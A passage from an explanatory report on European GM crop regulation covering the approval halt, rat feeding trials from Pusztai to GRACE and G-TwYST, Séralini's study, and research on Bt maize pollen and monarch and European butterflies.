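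The loss of customers is much harder to separate from the halt, because it happened at the same time. In June 1999 the supermarket chain Carrefour helped set up a group critical of GM crops, and in March 2000 a French parliamentary inquiry found that food companies were unwilling to use GM ingredients. A company that expected shops to refuse its maize had little reason to test it in Europe, whatever ministers decided. Public hostility also contributed to both the retailers' refusals and the governments' votes, so ending the halt would not have removed that hostility.

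A comparison between countries shows how much depended on national conditions, since the halt was the same for all of them. The first column of figures comes from Lheureux and Menrad and the second from the Commission's later study, which covers about half as many years:

| Country | Applications, 1991–2001 | Applications under the new directive, to the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | more than 500 | 73 |
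| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |

Spain received more applications per year than before. It requires a new application every year, which inflates its count, but it still ranked first when the Commission's study adjusted for the number of sites and years. Farmers there were already growing Bt maize, and activists attacked far fewer trials than in France or Britain. Italy's trials ended because a law of January 2005 required official protocols for each species before anyone could plant a GM crop, and the ministry had still not approved any 19 years later, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*. In the Netherlands, press reports from 2002 reposted by GMWatch blamed both protesters and an environment minister accused of stalling permits.

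Field-trial applications rose after the halt ended in 2004 but did not return to their earlier level, which suggests that the halt was not the only obstacle. The register recorded 264 applications in 1997 and 111 in 2007. Of the 2007 applications, 31 came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, so the older members had about 80, less than a third of the 1997 total. A second decline began in 2010, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*.

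The halt could still have contributed to the decline, even though trials recovered only weakly afterwards. Lheureux and Menrad had warned that research groups, once broken up, would be slow to form again. Companies also still had little prospect of approval for planting, and the next approval came only in 2010. But part of the decline began before the halt. Trials of crops with altered starch, oils or other qualities had been falling since 1995, as they had in the United States, and technical difficulty and cost are likelier causes of that fall than the halt. The halt was probably a major reason companies stopped applying, but the register cannot show how much of the overall decline it caused.

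### The safety questions that need a field

Governments kept paying for safety research while companies were cancelling products. On 23 June 1999, the French government decided to support a moratorium and announced a new research programme on the environmental effects of GM crops. The Commission's budget for safety research also grew. By 2010, INRA had also stopped developing GM varieties, citing public distrust, and kept only its work on assessing them, according to de La Hamaide (2010), in *French researcher halts development of GMO crops*.

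Funding could not replace field trials, however. The heads of four French public research organisations argued that field trials are the last check on results from greenhouses and mathematical models, including results about environmental risk (statement in *Four public research organisation chiefs condemn the destruction of GMO crops*, innovations-report). A greenhouse experiment can show whether a toxin kills a particular insect, but it is much less useful for finding out how far pollen travels, what happens to the weeds and insects on a farm, or how soil life changes over several seasons.

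Attacks on field trials after the halt show that vandalism could destroy biosafety research. A team at Giessen in Germany was testing whether GM barley, which makes enzymes that break down fungi, also harms the beneficial fungi that live with most land plants. Activists damaged the trial, but the researchers could still evaluate parts of it, according to GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field*. In July 2011 masked attackers destroyed German government-funded trials intended to develop a simpler system for testing GM plants before approval. In one set of Swiss trials, security cost 78 cents for every euro spent on research.

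Applications in the register also shifted away from oilseed rape and sugar beet. Oilseed rape fell from 21% of applications up to 2001 to 3% from then until 2007, and sugar beet fell from 16% to 1%. Both can cross with wild relatives in Europe, so they raise harder safety questions about gene flow than maize, which has no wild relatives there and came to account for more than half of all applications. Outside large research programmes, researchers therefore had fewer chances to study these two crops outdoors. The number of applications can understate the amount of research, however, because a single programme can cover hundreds of fields, as Britain's farm-scale evaluations did during the halt.

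Food safety research depended less on field trials in Europe. To analyse a plant's composition or feed it to rats, scientists could grow it under glass or obtain the grain from countries where farmers already sold it.

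## Feeding trials, from Pusztai's potatoes to the EU's two-year rat studies

To test a GM crop as food, researchers feed it to one group of animals and its non-GM counterpart to another, then compare the animals' health. They mix the whole crop into the feed to look for changes that nobody predicted. If they already suspect one substance, such as a new Bt protein, they can purify it and test it alone.

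### What the rats eat

GRACE, an EU project that ran from 2012 to 2015, tested the Bt maize MON 810 on five groups of rats for 90 days. Each group had 16 males and 16 females. Steinberg (2019), in *Mandatory 90-day feeding trials in rats*, sets out the diets:

| Group | Maize in the feed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% comparator |
| 2 | 11% MON 810 and 22% comparator |
| 3 | 33% MON 810 |
| 4 | 33% of an ordinary variety |
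| 5 | 33% of another ordinary variety |

Every rat ate the same total amount of maize, so only the kind of maize differed. The two ordinary varieties showed the researchers how much rats differ when fed different conventional maizes. If rats fed GM maize and rats fed its comparator differ no more than that, the inserted gene is unlikely to be the cause.

The researchers weighed the rats every week. At the end they tested the blood, weighed the organs and examined tissue under a microscope. Ninety days is about an eighth of a laboratory rat's life, which is too short to study cancer. Cancer studies take about two years.

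The method comes from chemical testing, in which toxicologists can give animals many times the amount that people would ever encounter. They cannot do that with maize, because a rat that ate almost nothing else would lack protein and vitamins and might fall ill for reasons unrelated to the gene. Maize made up at most a third of the rats' diet in GRACE and up to half in a later project. If a GM maize contained one part per million of an unknown toxin, a rat on the GRACE diet would get at most a third of a part per million in its food, whereas a test of the pure toxin could use a dose a thousand times higher. Steinberg, who worked on both projects, calls whole-food trials "by their nature highly insensitive".

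### What a group of sixteen can show

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real difference. It depends on the size of the difference, how much the animals vary regardless of diet, and how many are tested.

In *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*, Schmidt, Schmidtke and colleagues (2016) pooled data from the rats that had eaten non-GM maize in GRACE's five trials. After 13 weeks the males weighed 422.9 g on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 23.5 g. The rats lived two to a cage and shared their food, so the researchers counted each cage as one unit, making eight units from sixteen rats.

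Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By those standards, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is roughly:

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ cages per group)

With eight cages on each diet, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is 2.8 × 23.5 × 0.5, or about 33 g. It would probably detect an 8% drop in male rats' weight caused by a GM maize, but would probably miss a 2% drop. To detect a difference of 10 g, the researchers would need 87 cages, or 174 male rats, on each diet.

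Other measurements vary much more than weight. The same formula gives these detectable differences for male rats, as a share of the average:

| Male rats per diet | Cages | Body weight | White blood cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 8% | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 7% | 36% |
| 50 | 25 | 4% | 22% |

These figures are approximate. The formula slightly overstates what the smallest groups can detect, while the pooled data overstate the variation within any single trial, because average weights differed between trials. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave an example in which a difference of one standard deviation or less mattered little to health, and calculated that each diet needed 16 rats of each sex. By the formula above, a trial of that size can detect a difference of one standard deviation only if the effect is the same in males and females, so that researchers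 can analyse all 16 cages together.

A trial can also raise false alarms. GRACE compared about 45 blood and organ measurements for each sex, so comparing two maizes would produce about two significant differences per sex by chance, on average, even if the maizes were identical. A single significant difference therefore means little unless it recurs in another trial or fits with other differences, as when a heavier liver accompanies abnormal liver enzymes.

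### Pusztai's potatoes

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was an authority on lectins, proteins that bind to sugars on the surface of cells. Some lectins, like the one in raw kidney beans, damage the gut. With money from the Scottish Office, his group tested potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene for a lectin that harms aphids. Earlier work had suggested that this lectin did rats little harm. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale.

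On 10 August 1998, before publishing the results, Pusztai told the television programme *World in Action* that rats fed the GM potatoes had grown slightly less and had weaker immune responses. He said he would not eat such food himself, and that it was very unfair to use "our fellow citizens as guinea pigs". Two days later the institute suspended him. It stopped him from speaking about the work and did not renew his contract. An internal audit then concluded that his data did not support what he had said on television.

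In February 1999 about twenty scientists signed a statement supporting Pusztai, and British newspapers covered the story widely. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent the available reports to six anonymous referees. In a review dated June 1999, the Society judged the work flawed in design, execution and analysis, and advised against drawing any conclusion from it. The groups were small, the researchers had made many comparisons, and the statistical methods were unsuitable. The GM and ordinary potatoes differed in composition. The team had added protein to some diets but not others and had apparently not taken its measurements blind, and its results were inconsistent between experiments.

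That October, *The Lancet* published a short paper by Pusztai and Stanley Ewen, a pathologist at Aberdeen University. It reported on six groups of six rats fed potato diets for ten days. The diets contained the GM potato, the unmodified parent, or the parent with snowdrop lectin mixed in, each either raw or boiled. Adding lectin to the parent potato let the researchers separate the effect of the lectin from any effect of the genetic modification.

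Ewen and Pusztai found a thicker stomach lining in rats fed GM potatoes and attributed this mainly to the lectin. In the small intestine, rats fed raw GM potatoes had deeper crypts, the pits where new gut cells form. Adding lectin to ordinary potatoes did not have the same effect, so they suggested that some other part of the inserted DNA, or the process of inserting it, might be responsible. If they were right, the problem could affect other GM crops too.

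The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. With six rats per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, and significant results from such small groups are often flukes or exaggerations. In the same issue, Harry Kuiper and two colleagues at a Dutch food-safety institute pointed out that the potatoes differed in starch, sugars and natural toxins as well as in the lectin, and that the diets were short of protein. The trial also did not include potatoes grown from tissue culture without the added gene, so Ewen and Pusztai could not separate the effects of the inserted DNA from those of regrowing the plant from cells.

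Ewen and Pusztai replied that all the diets had contained equal energy and protein, so a shortage of protein could not explain differences between the groups. Pusztai's defenders added that if a GM potato differed from its parent in composition, that was a reason to investigate it. They also thought it unfair of the Royal Society to judge internal reports of unfinished work, and *The Lancet* had called the Society's intervention "breathtaking impertinence". They had a point about how the institutions treated him, but the experiment was still flawed, and it showed neither that genetic modification was harmful nor that these potatoes were safe. A larger trial with the missing control would have been more useful than any of the reviews, but no laboratory published one with the same potatoes.

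### The food projects of the halt years

The EU did pay for a test of the same snowdrop lectin in rice. In SAFOTEST, the Danish-led project to improve the 90-day trial, researchers fed rats balanced diets that were 60% experimental rice. One kind of rice contained a Bt protein, another the snowdrop lectin and a third the kidney-bean lectin.

The Bt rice produced a few small differences within the normal range and no sign of harm. The snowdrop rice produced several significant differences. Poulsen and colleagues (2007) considered none of them harmful, but wrote that the design did not allow them to conclude that this rice was safe. They had not included a group eating ordinary rice with added lectin, so they could not tell whether the lectin or some other change in the plant had caused the differences. Pusztai's trial had included such a group, though it was far too small.

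For the kidney-bean rice, the team first tested the pure lectin on rats to learn its effects. It then compared the parent rice, the GM rice, and the GM rice with extra lectin. Rats that ate the lectin had changes in the weight of the stomach, small intestine and pancreas. This is the best evidence from these projects that a whole-food trial can detect a toxin in a GM plant. But a trace of an unknown toxin would be much harder to detect, since these rats ate about 30 mg of a known poison per kilogram of body weight each day and the researchers knew which organs to examine.

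GMOCARE ran standard chemical analyses of GM plants and also tried out methods that measure hundreds of proteins, compounds or active genes at once. Lehesranta and colleagues (2005), whose work was part of the project, compared 1,111 proteins across potato varieties and found that 1,077 differed in quantity between at least some varieties. When they compared GM potatoes with their controls, only nine proteins differed. These methods can find changes too small to affect a rat, but they cannot show whether a change is harmful. They would be most useful for deciding whether there is anything to test on animals.

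The third project, ENTRANSFOOD, was a network coordinated by Kuiper, who had criticized Pusztai's paper. It ran no feeding trials. Its scientists reviewed the available methods and recommended in 2004 that assessors first examine the plant's composition and the new protein, and feed the whole food to animals only if those results gave them a reason to. EFSA followed much the same practice for the next nine years.

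Most of this came too late to affect the halt. SAFOTEST published its rat trials in 2007, three years after the Commission approved the sweet corn.

### Séralini's two-year study

Snell (2012) reviewed 24 longer feeding studies, some lasting up to two years and others following several generations of animals, and found no sign of a health hazard.

That September, Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen, published a two-year study with very different results. His team tested NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates glyphosate, and Roundup, the weedkiller containing glyphosate. The team divided 200 rats into groups of ten males and ten females. Three groups ate the maize at different doses, three ate maize sprayed with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup. The remaining group served as the control for all nine. The team reported earlier deaths, more breast tumours,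 and damage to the liver and kidneys. Photographs of rats with huge tumours appeared around the world. In a question to the Commission entitled *New study questions safety of GMOs for human and animal health* (2012), Green members of the European Parliament called the results "extremely worrying" and industry's testing "entirely inadequate".

Séralini's groups were much too small to support his claims. International guidelines ask for at least 50 rats of each sex per group in a cancer study, and he used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop tumours in old age without any treatment. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with seven of ten in the worst group on GM maize. If the maize had no effect, an exact statistical test gives a probability of about 7% for a gap at least that large, and picking out the worst of several groups makes such a gap more likely. The effects also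 did not rise steadily with the dose. Séralini suggested that they worked through hormones, which do not always follow a simple dose pattern, but his study could not test this.

EFSA rejected the study in November 2012, and the journal retracted it a year later. The editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Another journal republished the paper in 2014.

Séralini answered that he had designed a toxicity study, not a cancer study, and had used the same strain of rat as Monsanto's own 90-day trial of the maize. Meyer and Hilbeck (2013) compared the two trials and argued that EFSA had accepted weaknesses in Monsanto's that it condemned in Séralini's. Their complaint about EFSA's consistency was fair, but if both trials were weak, a better one was needed, and the EU soon funded it.

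### A compulsory trial with a review date

The EU made the 90-day trial compulsory in 2013. Member states' representatives approved the rule in February, five months after Séralini's paper, and it took effect in December. A company applying to sell a GM food or feed had to run the trial for each new genetic modification, whether or not earlier tests had raised concerns.

Séralini's study probably made the EU's rule requiring 90-day feeding trials harder to oppose, but it was not the only reason for the rule. Agence Europe's *EuropaBio unhappy that Commission sticking by 90-day GM food and feed trials* (2016) describes the rule as imposed in the wake of the study. GMWatch's *More heavy criticism of EFSA* reports a meeting at which Ladislav Miko of the Commission's health department accepted EFSA's rejection of the paper, but said it had raised issues that needed answering to calm public concern,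 and announced new assessment rules. But according to Schmidt and colleagues, governments and the Commission had been arguing about compulsory trials long before the study. Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*, write that the Commission wanted the requirement to help member states agree. Most of this group work for seed companies, which pay for the trials, so they have an interest in calling the rule political.

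Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) obliged the Commission to monitor GRACE's results, review the 90-day requirement in light of new science, and publish the review by 30 June 2016. This was more precise than the governments' declarations of June 1999 because it set a date and named the relevant research, but it did not specify what findings, if any, would end the requirement.

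### What GRACE and G-TwYST found

GRACE, which cost €7.8 million, ran four 90-day trials and a one-year trial with two varieties of MON 810, the only GM crop European farmers were growing. Kleter and De Schrijver (2019), in *The scientific rationale behind 90-day feeding trial requests*, list two related projects. G-TwYST cost €3.8 million and tested NK603, the maize Séralini had tested, in two 90-day trials and one two-year trial. GMO90+, a French project with a €3.7 million budget, tested both maizes for up to six months. None of the three projects found harm from the genetic modification.

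The GRACE trials produced many significant differences. In the first trial, 29% of the measurements differed between males eating 33% GM maize and the controls. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so critics could reasonably ask for an explanation. The best explanation comes from the repeat trials. In the first trial, males eating 11% GM maize had 24 millimoles more sodium per litre of blood than the controls. In two further trials with the same variety, the difference was less than half a millimole, and in a trial with the other variety, sodium was significantly lower than in the controls. Schmidt and colleagues found no difference that appeared in all five trials. The repeats used smaller groups or maize from other harvests, so they could have missed a subtle effect, but they were very unlikely to miss one as large as the first sodium result. GRACE's *Final Report Summary* concludes that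 trials without a specific question can generate random significant differences that do not help assess risk.

G-TwYST handled null results better by testing for equivalence as well as for differences. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a fixed limit. Ruling one out is much stronger evidence than reporting that no difference was found. The researchers based the limit on how much rats fed ordinary maize had varied in GRACE. In the trial with up to 50% maize in the diet, 46 of 648 comparisons showed a significant difference, somewhat more than the 32 expected by chance, but the researchers could rule out a difference beyond the limit in 643. The exceptions involved cholesterol, phosphorus and, in females, kidney weight, all of which varied more within the groups than they had in GRACE.

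The two-year trial did not reproduce Séralini's findings. Testbiotech, a German group critical of GM crops, accepted in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* that the trial provided no evidence of harm to the rats' health. It objected that the researchers had sprayed the maize less often and less heavily than farmers do, so the feed contained unusually little glyphosate. That limits what the trial can show about weedkiller residues, but it matters less to whether the inserted gene is harmful.

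*Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), a joint policy brief from GRACE and G-TwYST, advised the EU to drop the compulsory trial. The rat trials had added nothing to what earlier analyses of the plants had shown about the safety of the two maizes. The brief recommended keeping feeding trials for cases where those analyses raised a particular concern. *90‐day rodent feeding studies on whole GM food/feed* (Devos, Naegeli and colleagues, 2016) had also argued that compulsory trials were unlikely to find unexpected hazards. EU law requires scientists to use as few animals as they can, and a single trial with the first GRACE design uses 160 rats.

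A good objection to this advice is that both projects tested maizes that assessors already considered safe, and a test cannot show its value where there is no hazard to find. To measure how often a 90-day trial catches a hazard that other methods miss, researchers would have to run it on plants with hidden hazards. SAFOTEST came closest with its kidney-bean rice, but chemists could easily have found that toxin without feeding it to rats. The case against compulsory trials therefore rests more on the arithmetic of dose and group size than on the results from the two maizes.

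### The review that was due in 2016

GRACE finished in time, but the Commission did not publish its review by 30 June 2016. Agence Europe reported a few days later that EuropaBio, the industry association, was complaining about the missed deadline. The Commission could have argued that G-TwYST and GMO90+ were still running, but the requirement remained after both projects ended in 2018.

In June 2019 EFSA's network of national GMO experts discussed a survey of its members. Representatives of 20 countries wanted 90-day trials only where there was a clear question to answer. Those of five countries wanted a trial for every application, and the position of another six was unclear. One supporter of routine trials replied that a study of one GM crop could not show what would happen with another. Another argued that chemical analysis covers a limited number of compounds, so a feeding trial might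 catch what it misses. Bauer-Panskus, Bohn and colleagues (2020), in *Summary report of the results from the RAGES project 2016-2019*, similarly argue that EFSA judges a plant by its separate compounds and neglects how they act together. This is a sensible reason to want a test of the whole food, but the available test is not sensitive enough to do that well.

The requirement still stood in 2026. In March, the Brussels think tank Re-Imagine Europa, in *Reimagining Regulation for Accelerated Progress* (2026), described the trial as mandatory for each new modification and called on the Commission to amend the regulation. Companies can ask for an exemption, but according to Garcia-Alonso and colleagues EFSA rarely grants one. The EU kept the rule even though research it had paid for found that the rule was mostly not useful. The research persuaded many of the experts, or confirmed what they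 already thought, but Article 12 did not oblige the Commission to act on it. Evidence from rats was also irrelevant if the rule's main purpose was to help governments agree.

The 2013 regulation at least raised the standard of the trials. An older study of the herbicide-tolerant maize T25 had used ten rats of each sex per diet but kept them five to a cage, so each group had only two experimental units, the cages. EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified maize GA21 × T25* records that the agency's experts considered this too few and that the company had to run a new trial, which found no harm. The company behind another maize, TC1507, had to repeat a trial that EFSA had previously accepted.

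EFSA's experts still see little use for many of these trials. In their *Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72*, on an application from 2025, they call animal studies of the crop "unnecessary" given their other results. The next paragraph of the assessment describes 90-day rat studies of the soybean's two parent lines, which the company had supplied because the regulation required them.

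## The monarch butterfly and the step from laboratory hazard to field risk

In a feeding trial, researchers decide how much maize each rat eats, but in the field an insect that a Bt toxin could kill may never encounter a lethal dose. Risk assessors therefore distinguish a hazard, which is the capacity to do harm, from a risk, which also depends on how many animals encounter a harmful amount. In May 1999, an American experiment on monarch butterflies showed that Bt maize pollen could be a hazard. More than two dozen scientists worked until September 2001 to estimate the risk.

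### Four days on dusted leaves

Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and beside maize fields. Bt maize makes a toxin against the caterpillars of certain moths. Because butterflies are closely related to moths, pollen containing the toxin might also harm monarch caterpillars. John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell University, noticed how much milkweed there was while studying the corn borer on a government grant, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Three Years Later* (2002).

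Losey, Linda Rayor and Maureen Carter dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize or ordinary maize, and left others clean. Each group had 25 three-day-old caterpillars, five to a leaf. After four days, 56% of those on the Bt pollen were alive, compared with all of those in the other two groups. The survivors on Bt pollen averaged 0.16 g, less than half the 0.38 g of caterpillars on clean leaves. Caterpillars ate less when the leaves carried ordinary pollen, and much less when they carried Bt pollen.

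Losey and his colleagues matched the dusting by eye to leaves from maize fields and did not count the pollen grains, so the result could not show what dose was harmful. The caterpillars had no clean leaf to move to. The ordinary pollen used for comparison came from an unrelated variety, when a closely related one would have been better. Most importantly, the experiment could not show how many wild caterpillars feed on dusted leaves during the eight to ten days when a field sheds pollen. The team asked for more data on the risk.

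Jesse and Obrycki (2000) at Iowa State University had already come closer to field conditions in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*. They let pollen fall naturally on milkweed in a maize field, then fed the leaves to caterpillars for two days. Twenty percent of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen died, compared with 3% on leaves without pollen and none on leaves with ordinary pollen. These results made it hard to dismiss the Cornell deaths as the result of applying too much pollen with a spatula.

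### The weeks before the June Council

*Nature* published the Cornell paper on 20 May 1999, about five weeks before Europe's environment ministers issued their declarations on the halt. The Independent called the paper the "strongest evidence yet" that GM crops put wildlife at significant risk, but an experiment with 25 caterpillars on dusted leaves could not support that claim. Losey received about 60 calls, according to The Scientist's *Bt or not Bt*. *Nature*'s editor wrote to journalists to correct the BBC's suggestion that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

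*Butterflies and Bt corn*, a brochure from the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service, later stated that the European Commission had reacted to the monarch paper by freezing the approval process for Bt maize. The brochure was partly funded by industry and cites no European source. Even if it is right, the freeze stopped very little, because governments had already been blocking approvals for about a year. The monarch paper did not start the halt, though it may have made ministers more willing to suspend approvals formally.

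### Who paid for the reply

American farmers kept planting Bt maize while scientists studied the risk to monarchs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the toxin in Bt crops as a pesticide, had approved the first Bt maize in 1995. It assumed that the toxin could harm monarchs but thought few would be in maize fields, so it did not require a test on them. It also expected Bt varieties to make up about 5% of the country's field maize by 2000, but they had reached 26% by 1999.

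Biotechnology companies paid for about 60% of the early follow-up research, which scientists presented at a meeting in November 1999. Before the meeting ended, the industry's trade association sent reporters a press release saying that the scientists were likely to find no hazard to monarchs. Some of the scientists disagreed, and critics distrusted the results.

The Department of Agriculture and an industry group then put $100,000 each into a joint fund. The five-member committee that chose the projects included a Monsanto scientist and Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that had publicised the Cornell paper. Canada paid for similar work in Ontario. The committee awarded grants in April 2000, the teams did their fieldwork that summer, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published six papers online on 14 September 2001. The work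 moved quickly in large part because the EPA's approvals of Bt maize were about to expire and the agency had told companies to supply monarch data by March 2001.

Half the money still came from companies that sold maize. But Mellon, who had no wish to please Monsanto, called the process "a model way" to find out whether a risk exists. Lincoln Brower, a monarch biologist, still wanted independent scientists to test GM crops before approval.

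### Toxicity times exposure

The researchers agreed on common methods so that they could combine their results. In tests lasting up to five days, they found significant harm from the common maize types Bt11 and MON 810 and the newer TC1507 only above 1,000 pollen grains per square centimetre of leaf. Milkweed inside maize fields carried an average of 171 grains per square centimetre, compared with 63 at the edge of the field, 14 at two metres and 8 at four to five metres. About 95% of leaf samples had fewer than 600 grains, and one rainfall removed 86% of the pollen from leaves outside a field.

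Exposure also depended on timing. In Ontario, 62% of young caterpillars were feeding while maize shed pollen, compared with 40% in Minnesota and Wisconsin, 20% in Maryland and 15% in Iowa. Bt varieties covered 26% of North American maize fields in 2001.

A rough upper estimate of the risk multiplies these figures:

share feeding during pollen shed × share of maize that is Bt × share of leaves with harmful pollen

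Suppose every caterpillar lives in a maize field and 5% of the leaves there are harmful. Both assumptions are meant to be pessimistic, since many monarchs breed elsewhere and the 5% includes every sample above 600 grains, not just those above 1,000. For Minnesota and Wisconsin, this gives 0.40 × 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.0052, or about five caterpillars in a thousand.

Mark Sears of the University of Guelph led the researchers' own risk assessment, which used more detailed figures. He told the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology that fewer than 1% of North American monarchs would be exposed to enough pollen at the right time to affect their growth even subtly.

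The fieldwork also showed that the EPA had been wrong about where monarchs lay their eggs. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *Q&A*, many laid them on milkweed inside the fields, where pollen was thickest, although scientists had expected them to use milkweed at the edges. The agency's favourable conclusion still held for the common maize types, but only because their pollen contained little toxin.

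This leaves the Cornell deaths unexplained, since that pollen came from Bt11, one of the types that later looked harmless at field densities. The leaves may have carried far more pollen than the team thought. Or the pollen may have been contaminated with ground-up anthers, the pollen-making parts of the flower, which contain more toxin than the pollen itself. In later laboratory tests, the harm disappeared when researchers sieved out the anther fragments. Nobody can check either explanation without knowing the original dose.

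Four of the scientists involved, including Losey and Obrycki, thought the question was still open. In September 2001 they asked the EPA to renew its approval of Bt maize for only one year, because caterpillars might eat whole anthers that fell on milkweed. Sears replied that an anther is very large relative to a caterpillar.

The calls for longer studies were justified, because the short tests had missed a real effect. In later experiments, caterpillars were exposed to Bt pollen throughout the period when maize sheds it, at densities normal inside fields, and about 24% fewer reached adulthood. Using 24% instead of 5% in the rough calculation raises the upper estimate for Minnesota and Wisconsin from 0.5% to 2.5%. The researchers still judged the risk to the whole population to be small because few monarchs were exposed.

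### The maize that did harm caterpillars

Plant scientists use the word "event" for one successful insertion of a gene and all the plants descended from it. Event 176, made by the company that became Syngenta, was the earliest Bt maize. Its pollen affected monarch caterpillars at only 10 grains per square centimetre, and the average leaf carried more than that even two metres outside a field. The maize made a lot of toxin in its pollen and too little in the stalk, where corn borers feed, so it was more dangerous to butterflies and less useful to farmers. In one of the six papers, *Effects of exposure to event 176 Bacillus thuringiensis corn pollen*, Zangerl, McKenna and colleagues (2001) found that the pollen could also cause non-lethal harm to black swallowtail butterflies in the field.

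The same rough calculation shows how much depended on which maize farmers chose. For Event 176 it assumes that pollen on every leaf inside a field is harmful, and it again puts every caterpillar in a maize field:

| Region | Bt11 and MON 810, at 26% of maize | Event 176, at 2% of maize | Event 176, had it reached 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Minnesota and Wisconsin | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10% |
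| Maryland | 0.3% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Iowa | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4% |

Event 176 never covered more than 2% of American maize land, but the EPA had set no limit on how much could be planted. Karen Oberhauser, one of the monarch researchers, considered this a failure of the approval process and thought it was lucky that the maize had sold badly. Syngenta decided in 2000 to withdraw it. According to *Are Bt crops safe?*, a 2003 article by Mendelsohn, Kough and other EPA staff, its American registrations expired in April and June 2001. Farmers could use up the remaining seed until 2003. The research confirmed that withdrawing Event 176 was wise, but poor sales had probably already led Syngenta to do so.

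Europe could not rely on the same luck. The Bt maize that Spanish farmers grew during the halt was Event 176.

### European butterflies and soil

European researchers had much less field data than the Americans. Perry, Devos and colleagues (2010), in *A mathematical model of exposure of non-target Lepidoptera to Bt-maize pollen*, therefore combined laboratory tests with measurements of how pollen spreads. They studied two butterflies, the peacock and the red admiral, whose caterpillars eat nettles, and the diamondback moth, a cabbage pest that is very sensitive to the toxin. For a butterfly caterpillar *E* metres from a field of MON 810, they put the worst-case chance of death at:

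e^(−0.359*E*) ÷ (33.25 + e^(−0.359*E*))

This gives 2.9% at the edge of the field and 0.5% at five metres. The model then adjusts for rain, timing, the area planted with MON 810 and the share of nettles growing near fields. The worst-case death rate was below one in 1,572 for the butterflies and one in 392 for the moth in all eleven regions modelled across Germany, Italy, Hungary and Spain.

The figures look much worse for Event 176, whose pollen contained about 31 times as much toxin. In the laboratory, about 187 grains per square centimetre killed half of the youngest peacock caterpillars. Nettles have hairy leaves that hold pollen well, and the model by Perry and colleagues estimates that those at the edge of a maize field carry about 220 grains per square centimetre. Far fewer than half of the caterpillars would have died in the field, however, because they shelter in webs and often hatch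 when maize is not shedding pollen. In Spain, few butterflies and moths of any kind are about when it does. Even so, Europe had good reason to study the Bt maize it was already growing.

The estimates for MON 810 remained in dispute. Critics thought they understated the risk to protected species, and the modellers defended them in *Response to Kruse-Plass et al. (2017)*. EFSA's *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report* still calls the risk to extremely sensitive species "hypothetical", because scientists have not identified any species that sensitive. It says this is mainly because they have tested few species other than pests. The agency's experts advise leaving 20 metres between MON 810 and protected habitats where sensitive species may live.

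The European Commission also funded work on other insects and on soil. BT-BIONOTA, one of the projects in the Commission's 2010 book, studied pollinators, plant-eating insects and their natural enemies, and found very few negative effects. ECOGEN, which also studied the economics of GM crops, compared soil organisms under Bt and ordinary maize. The differences it found were generally smaller than those caused by soil type, season or the choice of ordinary variety.

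The toxin mostly breaks down quickly in soil. Mendelsohn and colleagues reviewed data in which half of the toxin in maize tissue was gone after 1.6 days and 90% after 15 days. Some of it can bind to clay and stay active for much longer, but the studies they reviewed found no effect on earthworms, springtails or soil microbes.

Reviews that pool many field experiments have found similar results, though these depend on what the Bt fields are compared with. In 2007 the ecologist Michelle Marvier and her colleagues combined 42 experiments on Bt maize and cotton. Insects and other invertebrates that the toxin does not target were generally more abundant in Bt fields than in ordinary fields sprayed with insecticide, but some groups were less abundant than in unsprayed ordinary fields. In 2022 Michael Meissle, Steven Naranjo and Jörg Romeis reviewed the field studies of Bt maize and found little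 effect on most groups, although parasitic wasps that depend on the target pests declined.

Defenders of Bt maize usually compare it with sprayed fields. The Agricultural Research Service wrote that the alternative to Bt maize "is insecticide use by farmers". But Kevin Steffey, an entomologist in Illinois, told the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology that most growers had done nothing about corn borers before Bt maize, because the insects were hard to find and spraying did not work well. For those farms, an unsprayed field is the fairer comparison.

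### How far the answer travelled

On 16 October 2001, about a month after the six papers appeared, the EPA renewed its approvals of the remaining Bt maize types until 2008 and asked for further studies of longer exposure. European governments were still waiting for labelling and traceability rules and did not resume approvals.

The public heard much less about it. The papers came out three days after the attacks of 11 September, which dominated the news. Richard Hellmich, one of the researchers, doubted that they would have got much coverage anyway, because finding no effect makes a weaker story than finding harm. Dickson wrote on the science news site SciDev.Net in 2002 that the scientific controversy had largely faded but the public still remembered the image of dead monarchs. Nobody seems to have measured how many Europeans heard either story, so this is an informed impression. But the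 review *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (2022) still listed the Cornell paper among those that had increased mistrust of GM crops.

Prospect's *The butterfly flap* reported that Greenpeace and other groups in Britain were still citing the monarch experiment in the national debate on GM crops four years after it was published. The magazine described it as an experiment "in the cornfields of America", although the caterpillars were kept in plastic boxes for the four days it lasted.

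## Britain's farm-scale evaluations

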